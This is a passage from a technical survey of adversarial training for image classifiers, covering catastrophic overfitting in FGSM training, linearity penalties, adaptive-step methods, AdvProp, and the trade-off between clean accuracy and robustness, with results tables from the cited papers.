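s(t) = 1 − 4t + 8·ReLU(t − 0.5)

The score falls as t increases from 0, so FGSM moves to t = 1. But the ReLU switches on at t = 0.5 and reverses the slope, so the score is back at 1 when t = 1 and the attack fails. A step half as long would have succeeded, because the score is −1 at t = 0.5 and the classifier mislabels every point between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75.

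Tramèr and colleagues measured the same kind of bend in the ImageNet network from the 2016 study. The one-step attack reached 19% of the multi-step attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained version. The average cosine between the one-step and multi-step changes fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so they were nearly at right angles. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply become flat.

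Simple attacks exploited this. With a budget of 16/256, a one-step attack on the network itself caused an error rate of 26.6%, but images made for a different network, Inception v4, caused 36.3%. When Tramèr and colleagues took a small random step before computing the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps caused only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient at the image.

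Their remedy was to take some of the training images from attacks on other networks with fixed weights, because distorting the new network's loss cannot weaken those attacks. For Inception v3, this lowered the worst error rate on adversarial images made using other networks from 40.8% to 33.4%, but multi-step attacks on the network itself worked about as well as before.

### Starting from a random point

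In 2020, a small change seemed to rescue FGSM training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, moved every pixel by a random amount η within the budget, computed the gradient there, took one step of size α and clipped the result to the budget:

δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇L(x + η)) )

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried training with a random first step on MNIST, but their network was only 18.0% accurate under 20 steps of PGD. They had used a more restricted random step and a shorter gradient step.

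The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, tested with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. "Free" training is an earlier method that uses each backward pass to update both the image and the weights. All the networks used the same standard techniques for fast training, including half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Minutes |
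|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image itself | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free" training | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

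Wong and colleagues' method matched the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training in 2017, and they described it as just as effective as PGD training. But PGD training with the same speed-ups was 4.6 points better. Those speed-ups also account for most of the saved time. The 2017 network had taken more than 80 hours to train, while PGD training with the speed-ups took 69 minutes, though on a different network. Replacing PGD with FGSM made training about six times faster again.

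The two zeros in the table are examples of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training first makes the network moderately robust, but then its robustness to PGD disappears within a single epoch, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Wong and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had dismissed FGSM training because of this collapse.

### What the random start does

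The random start delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) found that it raised the largest budget at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was zero. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), where training ran for longer, a random start moved the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

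Wong and colleagues thought that random starts help by making the training images more varied, since plain FGSM always moves each pixel by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every pixel pushed to one end of its permitted range. The pixel changes then varied in size no more than FGSM's, yet the network was 50.6% accurate under PGD, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training.

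They argued instead that a random start shortens the change. A pixel that starts on one side of its original value and steps towards the other ends up closer to where it began. For a step α of at most 2ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

With ε = 8 and α = 10 grey levels, this is 7.1 levels, compared with 8 for plain FGSM. The tangent is more accurate over the shorter distance, so plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels should work as well as FGSM with a random start. With early stopping, it reached a PGD accuracy of 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with a random start and 36.4% with the full step of 8 levels.

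*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives another explanation, which is that random starts help training recover after a collapse begins. In its main experiment, FGSM training used no random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network began to collapse. The network collapsed and recovered several times and remained robust. The two explanations are compatible, because a shorter step can make a collapse less likely and a better attack can reverse one. In the one-input example, a random start with a step of 1 lands on a mislabeled point a quarter of the time, so training would sometimes encounter the bend and correct it.

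### How the loss bends

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bend with the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

alignment = average of cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

Gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the budget and close to 0 if nearby gradients are almost at right angles. In the plain FGSM run, alignment dropped sharply around epoch 23, as PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the one-step attack had been almost as good as the multi-step one. The collapse also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so it does not require a deep network.

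Training on two-step attacks can also collapse. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. The final robust accuracy was zero with one or two steps, 45.9% with four and 46.1% with sixteen. The largest gap between the loss and its tangent was on the order of 10 in the networks trained with one or two steps, and around 0.1 in those trained with four or more.

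In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network that had been trained with FGSM steps of 8/255 and tested it with steps of different lengths. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, so the weaker attack did more damage, as in the one-input example. They call this epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had seen something similar on ImageNet when they kept the budget fixed.

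### The weight-drift account

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in finer detail by training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

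More frequent measurements showed that the cosine had already fallen from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. Images that the network classified by a narrow margin tended to lose their robustness first. A short attack is a poor test for the collapse, because after it the network still reached up to 86% accuracy against a three-step PGD attack, although ten steps broke the network.

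Pan also saved a running average of the weights, which moved 0.05% of the way toward the new weights after each update. The averaged network's PGD accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% while the current network collapsed.

To test whether the collapse shows up in the training loss, Pan moved the weights in a straight line from the average to their current values and recomputed the attack along the way. On the lines that ended at a collapsed network, PGD accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value, but the training loss never changed by more than 7.5%. Pan concluded that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss. The gradient then does little to bring them back, and random variation between batches can carry them further away.

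The loss may look flat partly because of its scale. Pan's training used label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 and gives the rest to the other classes. At the strength used, and on the usual definition, the loss on ten classes cannot fall below about 1.44, while a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss included this smoothing, a 7.5% change would cover a noticeable part of the range between these two values.

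Pan's remedy is to replace the current weights with their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. This threshold separates healthy runs, in which accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points, from collapses, which began with a dip of at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of 8 led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the final accuracy was 7.9%.

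The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training. The averaged weights eventually move towards the collapsed weights too, and without a limit on the number of resets, Pan's procedure reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs. Pan attributes this to a steady bias in the drift, which means that training keeps pushing the weights in the harmful direction. Such a bias weakens the case for purely random drift and fits the explanation of Tramèr and colleagues, in which bending the loss is one way to satisfy the training objective.

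For the reset to work, Pan had to add penalties on the difference between the network's scores for an image and for its attacked version. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with the penalties alone, and none of four collapsed with both penalties and resets. The four runs with both averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. But only one of them triggered a reset, and Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

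### Penalties that keep the loss linear

If collapse comes with a bent loss, one remedy is to penalise the bend directly. Qin and colleagues did this with local linearity regularisation (LLR). For a change δ, they measured the gap between the actual loss and the loss that the tangent predicts:

g(δ) = | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) |

The largest gap within the budget is γ. It limits how far any permitted change can move the loss:

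| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ·∇L(x) | + γ

The proof takes one line. The change in the loss is the part that the tangent predicts plus the part that it misses, and the missed part is at most γ. The attacked loss therefore stays near the original if the gradient is small and the loss is close to linear. LLR training minimises

L(x) + λγ + μ | δ*·∇L(x) |

where δ* is the change with the largest gap and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. Finding δ* takes gradient steps, as an attack does, but fewer are needed. For a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, Qin and colleagues used two steps where their PGD training used thirty.

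At a budget of 4/255, the LLR network labelled 72.7% of unaltered images and 47.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for the PGD-trained network. LLR training took 7 hours and PGD training took 36 on the same 128 processor cores. The attack used 200 steps and 20 random starts, which makes it less likely that gradient masking explains the LLR network's accuracy under attack, but it was run on only 1,000 images. At 16/255, no method reached 8% under attack, and LLR reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 51.2%. Qin and colleagues suspected that changes of this size alter what the photographs show, since attacked images contained faint parts of other objects.

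Even with this penalty, one step was too few on CIFAR-10. A network trained with a single step to find δ* had a robust accuracy of 1.6%, compared with 44.5% for two steps. A one-step search can miss the largest gap, just as a one-step attack can miss the most harmful image.

Other penalties measure non-linearity in different ways:

- Curvature regularisation (CURE), an earlier method by the lead author of DeepFool and other researchers, compares gradients at two points. It penalises ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖², where z points along the sign of the gradient and h is a small distance. Adversarial training also reduces curvature, and CURE imitates that effect at lower cost.
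- GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds λ(1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))) to FGSM training, with η a random point in the budget. The penalty contains gradients and training has to differentiate it again, which requires extra backward passes.
- ELLE (2024) avoids this second differentiation. It picks two random points a and b in the budget and a point c = ta + (1 − t)b between them, and penalises (L(c) − tL(a) − (1 − t)L(b))². If the loss is linear, the value at c is exactly the weighted average of the other two and the penalty is zero.

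CURE was less robust than LLR when Qin and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 with the same network design and their strongest attack. CURE reached 45.5% accuracy, PGD training 49.8%, TRADES 50.5% and LLR 52.8%. LLR used up to 15 steps per update in this comparison, so its training still took substantial computation. The published TRADES network, which has a slightly different design, scored 52.6% under the same attack.

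In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, GradAlign prevented the collapse, even at budgets where a random start failed. It was the only fast method they compared that did so, and its robust accuracy came close to that of ten-step PGD training.

### Why enforce linearity if it causes adversarial examples?

Making the loss more linear can help, even though Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. The danger comes from a steep slope, and a linear network with a small gradient is robust. Linearity only makes the gradient an accurate predictor of how the loss changes, which helps an attacker find harmful images but also helps training find them and correct the network's errors on them.

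Removing the ReLU from the one-input example leaves s = 1 − 4t, which is exactly linear. FGSM now finds the misclassified input at t = 1, where the score is −3. The network is no safer than before, but FGSM training now includes this error in its loss and can make the slope shallower. If training changes the score to s = 1 − 0.5t, the score stays positive over the whole budget.

A method therefore needs to keep the gradient small as well as accurate. GradAlign compares the directions of gradients but not their lengths, so it relies on the FGSM images in training to shrink the gradient. LLR has a separate term for this, and when Qin and colleagues removed it, robust accuracy fell from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet and from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10.

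LLR still worked fairly well without that term because it makes the loss linear, not the scores. Cross-entropy can never be negative. If the loss on an image is already near zero, it cannot fall much in any direction, and a nearly linear loss that cannot fall much in one direction cannot rise much in the opposite one. In symbols, L(x − δ) is at least 0 and at most L(x) − δ·∇L(x) + γ, so δ·∇L(x) is at most L(x) + γ. Putting this into the earlier bound gives

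L(x + δ) ≤ 2L(x) + 2γ

If an image has a loss of 0.1 and γ is 0.05, the loss under attack is at most 0.3, so the model still gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.74. Qin and colleagues prove a related result from a quadratic approximation of the loss.

The steep linear score s = 1 − 4t fails this stricter test. With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises from 0.31 at the image to 3.05 at t = 1, while the tangent at the image gives 1.39 there. For the gentler score s = 1 − 0.5t, the loss at t = 1 is 0.47 and the tangent gives 0.45. Penalizing the non-linearity of the loss would therefore push training from the steep score towards the gentle one, even though both scores are linear.

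You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, limit the movement of the scores more directly. With z for the scores on the original image and z′ for those on the attacked one, they train on

L(z) + (z′ − z)·∇L(z) + ¼ ‖z′ − z‖²

This is never less than the loss on the attacked image, because cross-entropy has limited curvature as a function of the scores. The last term penalises any large movement of the scores, whether or not it changes the label. You and Lee report higher robustness when they add this loss to existing fast methods. But the bound holds only for the attacked image used in training, so it doesn't cover a more harmful image that the one-step attack misses.

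### Adapting the step to the bend

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, does not add a penalty but shortens the attack's step when the loss bends. Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction p = sign(g) is quadratic, where g is the gradient at the start of the step and g′ is the gradient at its end. At the start, the slope along p is the L1 norm ‖g‖₁. After a step of size α, it is p·g′. The slope of a quadratic changes at a constant rate, so it reaches zero, and the loss its maximum, at a step of

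α / (1 − p·g′ / ‖g‖₁)

If the loss is linear, the two slopes are equal, the denominator is zero and the best step is as long as allowed. If the slope has fallen to zero by the end of the step, the step was the right length. If the slope at the end is equal in size but opposite in sign, as in the one-input example with the ReLU, the step should be half as long.

SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02, about 5 grey levels, and caps the result at twice the budget. It smooths the ratio of the slopes over past batches and uses the smoothed ratio to set the step for the next batch. Each pixel then gets a random step between zero and that value. Training computes both gradients anyway, so the adjustment adds almost no computation. A drop in the cosine between g and g′ can also be an early sign of collapse. In one FGSM run, the drop began about 50 batches before the accuracies under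 FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

The benefit is clearest on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images on which one-step training collapses more easily. In the table, N-FGSM uses stronger random noise than Wong and colleagues did and does not clip the result. AAER penalises attacked images whose loss is lower than that of the originals. The budget is 8/255. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

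| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

Teymourian and colleagues kept each method's settings the same across all datasets, which put methods that need tuning at a disadvantage. They also searched for better settings for the competing methods, but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. ELLE did stay robust on PathMNIST, but it needed much more time or memory.

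Without the adaptive step, SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST under ten steps of PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random step for each pixel lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is weak support for the SORA paper's view that varied step sizes matter in themselves. On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the longest permitted step after the first few batches, so the adaptation made little difference there.

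### Cost and robust accuracy

Pan compares fast methods under the same protocol, with a budget of 8/255. The table shows some of the AutoAttack accuracies, averaged over several runs. LIET is a 2025 method based on eliminating label information. Each run keeps the weights with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, which is why plain FGSM does not score zero.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
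|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's penalties with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

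ELLE's low figure on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 25 points across runs, so at least one run must have failed badly. ELLE's penalty therefore does not reliably prevent collapse, even though it targets non-linearity directly. GradAlign varied by only 0.6 points. LIET and Pan's method did better than both, so making the loss more linear is not the only way to make a network robust.

Averaging the weights raises the accuracy of PGD training by six points on CIFAR-10, which is more than the gap between most of the fast methods. Several fast methods appear to beat PGD only when PGD's weights are not averaged. Pan's method matches PGD with averaged weights on CIFAR-10 and does slightly better on the other datasets. It takes 1.05 hours per run, compared with about two hours for PGD and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest methods that use two forward passes per update. The reported runs on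 CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet never triggered a reset, so the gain there came from the penalties on the scores.

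## Does training on adversarial examples improve accuracy on ordinary images?

Training on adversarial examples sometimes improves accuracy on ordinary images, but the gains are small and rarely come with robustness. Some researchers use adversarial examples as data augmentation, like cropped or mirrored copies of a photograph, and care only about accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet, this has raised accuracy by up to about one percentage point. Others train classifiers to withstand attacks, which usually makes them less accurate on ordinary images. The robust classifiers on RobustBench are on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on these images than comparable networks with ordinary training.

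### Gains on handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues found the first clear gain in 2014. They trained a maxout network on MNIST digits and on FGSM versions of those digits with a budget of 0.25. The error rate on ordinary test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer errors per 10,000 digits. They then enlarged each layer from 240 to 1,600 units. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error rate of 1.14%. With it, five runs averaged 0.78%. Adversarial training therefore seemed to help most when the network was large enough to overfit the data. However, they also changed the rule for when to stop training, which may account for part of the difference.

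### Attacks that need no labels

An ordinary attack needs the correct label, because it raises the loss for the correct class. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) removed this requirement in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, and Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) developed the method further in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. They looked for the change r, with an L2 norm of at most ε, that moves the network's own class probabilities p as far as possible:

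max over r of D( p(x), p(x + r) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. Training adds this maximum to the ordinary loss. The new term doesn't use the correct label, so the network can also learn from unlabelled images. TRADES later used nearly the same term to improve robustness.

Finding r takes a small trick, because the gradient at r = 0 is zero, as in TRADES. For a small r, however,

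D ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and the worst r lies along the direction in which D curves most. The attack starts with a random direction d and computes the gradient a tiny step along it, which is proportional to Hd. Multiplying by H stretches each part of d according to its curvature. If the curvature is 10 for one pixel and 1 for another, the direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (6, 0.8), which points almost entirely along the first pixel. One such step was enough in practice, so the training takes at most three times as much computation as usual.

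The table shows test error rates from Miyato and colleagues. Training on random changes uses the same penalty, but leaves d as it is.

| Training | MNIST error | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.11% | 6.67% |
| Random changes | 0.84% | 6.30% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 0.79% | – |
| Adversarial, L2 | 0.71% | – |
| Virtual adversarial | 0.64% | 5.81% |

On MNIST, random changes produced more than half of the improvement. Much of the benefit there came from making the network's output smoother around each image, and choosing the worst direction for each change added the rest.

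Choosing the direction of the change mattered far more when labels were scarce. With labels for only 100 MNIST digits and the other training digits unlabelled, the error rate was 6.81% with random changes and 1.36% with virtual adversarial training. With 1,000 labels, the error rates were 1.58% and 1.27%. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, a small network had an error rate of 18.56% with random changes and 14.87% with virtual adversarial training. The penalty on unlabelled images moves the decision boundary away from regions where images are close together, so one labelled image can determine the label of a whole cluster.

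### AdvProp and separate batch normalisation

On ImageNet, training on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images had usually lowered accuracy on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) attributed the drop to batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts the mean of each internal value over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. During training it also keeps running averages of these statistics, which it uses at test time.

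Suppose an internal value has a standard deviation of 1 on both ordinary and adversarial images, but a mean of 0 on ordinary images and 2 on adversarial ones. An even mixture has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, which describes neither kind of image well. Normalizing with these statistics changes the value for a typical ordinary image from 0 to −0.71.

Their method, AdvProp, gives the attacked images their own batch-normalisation layers and shares every other weight. Its loss is

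L(x, y; main layers) + max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y; auxiliary layers)

Each training step attacks the batch through the auxiliary layers, computes both losses, and updates the weights to reduce their sum. The finished classifier keeps only the main layers. Xie and colleagues tested it on EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks from the small B0 to the large B7. The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet, with some figures calculated from the differences they report. Budgets are in grey levels.

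| Training | B0 | B6 | B7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 77.3% | 84.2% | 84.5% |
| Mixture, shared layers, budget 4 | 76.2% | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvProp, budget 4 | 77.1% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| AdvProp, budget 1 | 77.6% | 84.6% | 85.0% |

Larger networks gained more and could benefit from stronger attacks. On B7, the separate layers added only 0.1 points, because the plain mixture already helped. The layers mattered much more on ResNets, an older design, where the plain mixture lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points and AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. Kurakin and colleagues had lost accuracy on ImageNet with budgets of up to 16 grey levels. Xie and colleagues attributed their better results to using weaker attacks and stronger networks.

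The gains on the smaller EfficientNets call for some caution because Xie and colleagues chose the best of four attack strengths for each network using the same validation images on which they reported the result. B0 gained 0.3 points, or 150 images out of 50,000, while the choice of strength alone moved its accuracy by 0.5 points. The improvement on harder images is more convincing. On ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 difficult but unaltered photographs, B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% with AdvProp and to 40.4% with the plain mixture.

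Simpler ways of using attacked images did less well than AdvProp. Training B3 on attacked images alone lowered its clean accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. Training first on attacked and then on ordinary images gave 81.5%, and the same order raised B7's accuracy by 0.3 points. The type of attack hardly mattered, since AdvProp worked about equally well when only the attack's five small steps limited its total size. AdvProp's gains partly overlap with those from other augmentation. Compared with basic cropping and mirroring alone, adding AutoAugment (a learned set of image transformations) raised B7's accuracy by 0.5 points, adding AdvProp raised it by 0.9, and adding both raised it by 1.2.

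Each update with this method requires five attack steps and two training passes, about seven times the computation of an ordinary update. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp's accuracy dropped severely when it was limited to the computation used for ordinary training, which allowed only 15 epochs. For a fixed amount of computation, longer ordinary training may therefore be better.

### Vision transformers

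Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, found that AdvProp doesn't need separate batch statistics for ordinary and adversarial images. They trained a ResNet-50 with shared statistics but a separate learned scale and offset for each kind of image, and it matched AdvProp's accuracy on both. They also tried layers that normalise each image individually, so the two kinds never mix. Those networks still lost nearly all their robustness unless they had separate scales and offsets. The learned scales and offsets therefore matter more than the statistics, which Xie and colleagues had blamed.

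A vision transformer needs very few separate weights for ordinary and attacked images. It processes the squares of an image together with a classification token, a learned list of 768 numbers. Rebuffi and colleagues trained one token for ordinary images and another for attacked ones, and used the same 86 million other weights for both. They tested the network on ImageNet with 40 steps of PGD at 4/255.

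| Training of ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 82.64% | 0% |
| Attacked images only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Mixture, everything shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Mixture, two tokens, using the ordinary one | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Mixture, two tokens, using the adversarial one | 77.69% | 49.87% |

The token that improves clean accuracy leaves the network with almost no robustness, even though attacked images had half the weight in the training loss. Switching to the other token, which means replacing 768 numbers, restores the robustness but lowers clean accuracy by six points. Putting slightly more weight on attacked images raised the best accuracy to 83.76% on clean images and 52.19% under attack, but the two figures still came from different tokens. A user who doesn't know which images an attacker has altered has to pick one token or blend the two. Rebuffi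 and colleagues found that blending gives a smooth range of compromises between clean accuracy and robustness.

The attack used in training must also be strong enough to keep fooling the network. When Rebuffi and colleagues used one-step attacks, clean accuracy fell to about 81%, lower than with ordinary training, and accuracy against PGD attacks was zero even with the adversarial token. They suspected catastrophic overfitting. Training with two PGD steps avoided it, and using five hardly improved clean accuracy further.

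Pyramid adversarial training combines coarse and fine changes to the image. It reached 83.14% accuracy with the same transformer and no separate weights. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) saves computation by applying the same change to many images. This method improved accuracy on ordinary images only when training kept both the loss on those images and the pyramid structure.

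### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Training for robustness usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which no method can avoid this loss. Each image has a label of 1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is a constant η times the label, plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

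With 900 weak features and η = 0.1, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 cancels most of the noise, leaving a standard deviation of 1/30. The mean of this average is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. Its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the average.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.2 can shift every weak feature against the label. This moves the mean of their average from 0.1 to −0.1, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

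A cleverer classifier can't have both. Consider an image whose strong feature points to one class and whose weak features point to the other. If the image is unaltered, the strong feature is almost certainly wrong. If it has been attacked, the strong feature is probably right, because the attacker has reversed the weak ones. The features look the same in either case, so the classifier has to choose which mistake to make. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the clean error is at most δ, then

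robust accuracy ≤ (0.95 / 0.05) δ = 19δ

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. More training images don't change this limit, but in Schmidt and colleagues' model, enough images make a classifier both accurate and robust.

The mechanism also appears in an experiment on real digits. Tsipras and colleagues trained ordinary linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens, starting with only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. With few enough pixels, ordinary training produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training. The experiment shows that weak features can cause a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in a linear classifier, but it doesn't measure how much of the accuracy loss in deep networks they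 cause.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the images. They measured the L∞ distance between every training image and the nearest one with a different label. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212, or 54 grey levels, compared with a usual budget of 8. On MNIST and a simplified version of ImageNet, the smallest distance was an even larger multiple of the budget. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 24 levels after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

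If whole classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that labels every image with the nearest class is both accurate and robust. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class, so the classifier labels it correctly. A change smaller than r leaves the image less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the label stays the same. With the CIFAR-10 distance, r would be 27 grey levels.

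Yang and colleagues' argument is weakest where it generalizes from the images in a dataset to whole classes. The problem that Tsipras and colleagues built would pass the same test, yet its trade-off is provable. In the version with 900 weak features, a balanced training set of 50,000 images would almost certainly have no two images from different classes within a distance of 3, which is 15 times the attacker's budget. The classes would therefore look better separated than those of CIFAR-10, where the ratio is about 7. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent, though they concede that their measurements don't guarantee perfect results on new images. The measurements rule out only one cause of the trade-off, that ordinary images of different classes are extremely close together.

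Training experiments are evidence that current methods lose some accuracy unnecessarily. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.84% of unaltered training pictures correctly but only 83.51% of test pictures, while an ordinary network scored 93.81% on the test pictures. Much of the loss therefore comes from poor generalisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, improved generalisation. On SVHN, it raised a TRADES network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 91.85% to 94.10%, and its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. But on CIFAR-10, no robust network with dropout came within seven points of the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

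Training on more generated images raises clean accuracy further. Bunzel reports a clean accuracy of 96.0% on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary WRN-28-10. The adversarially trained versions listed by Huang and colleagues were 4.6 points lower with one million generated images and 3.6 points lower with 20 million. Huang and colleagues also report that guiding the classifier with a diffusion model's internal activations raised both clean and robust accuracy. This improves on other adversarial training, but it doesn't show that the robust classifier is more accurate than an ordinary one.

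Robust self-training is another way to add data. An ordinary classifier labels new images, and the robust network learns from them. Yang and colleagues tested only a version without extra images. On CIFAR-10, this version had up to 1.6 points higher clean accuracy than plain adversarial training, but it was less robust. Rice and colleagues' experiments with 500,000 extra images are a better guide to the value of such data, though the gain they found was in robust accuracy.

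### The gap on the leaderboard

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy without the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel's VanillaBench, published in July 2026, makes this comparison for 186 RobustBench models. The table shows how far the robust models fall short of their ordinary counterparts. Exact matches have the same architecture as the robust model, while the other matches have a related one.

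| Dataset and budget | Models matched | Mean loss | Exact matches | Mean loss, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 96 | 7.6 points | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 30 | 8.5 points |

Bunzel used approximate matches for 94 models because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with exactly the same architecture. This makes little difference on CIFAR-10, but the average loss on CIFAR-100 looks too high. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a stated loss of 20.21 points, which implies that the ordinary network scored 95.34%. Bunzel gives that same figure for a WRN-40-8 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss 5.6 points.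 The 14-point average from exact matches is more reliable, though it comes from only ten models.

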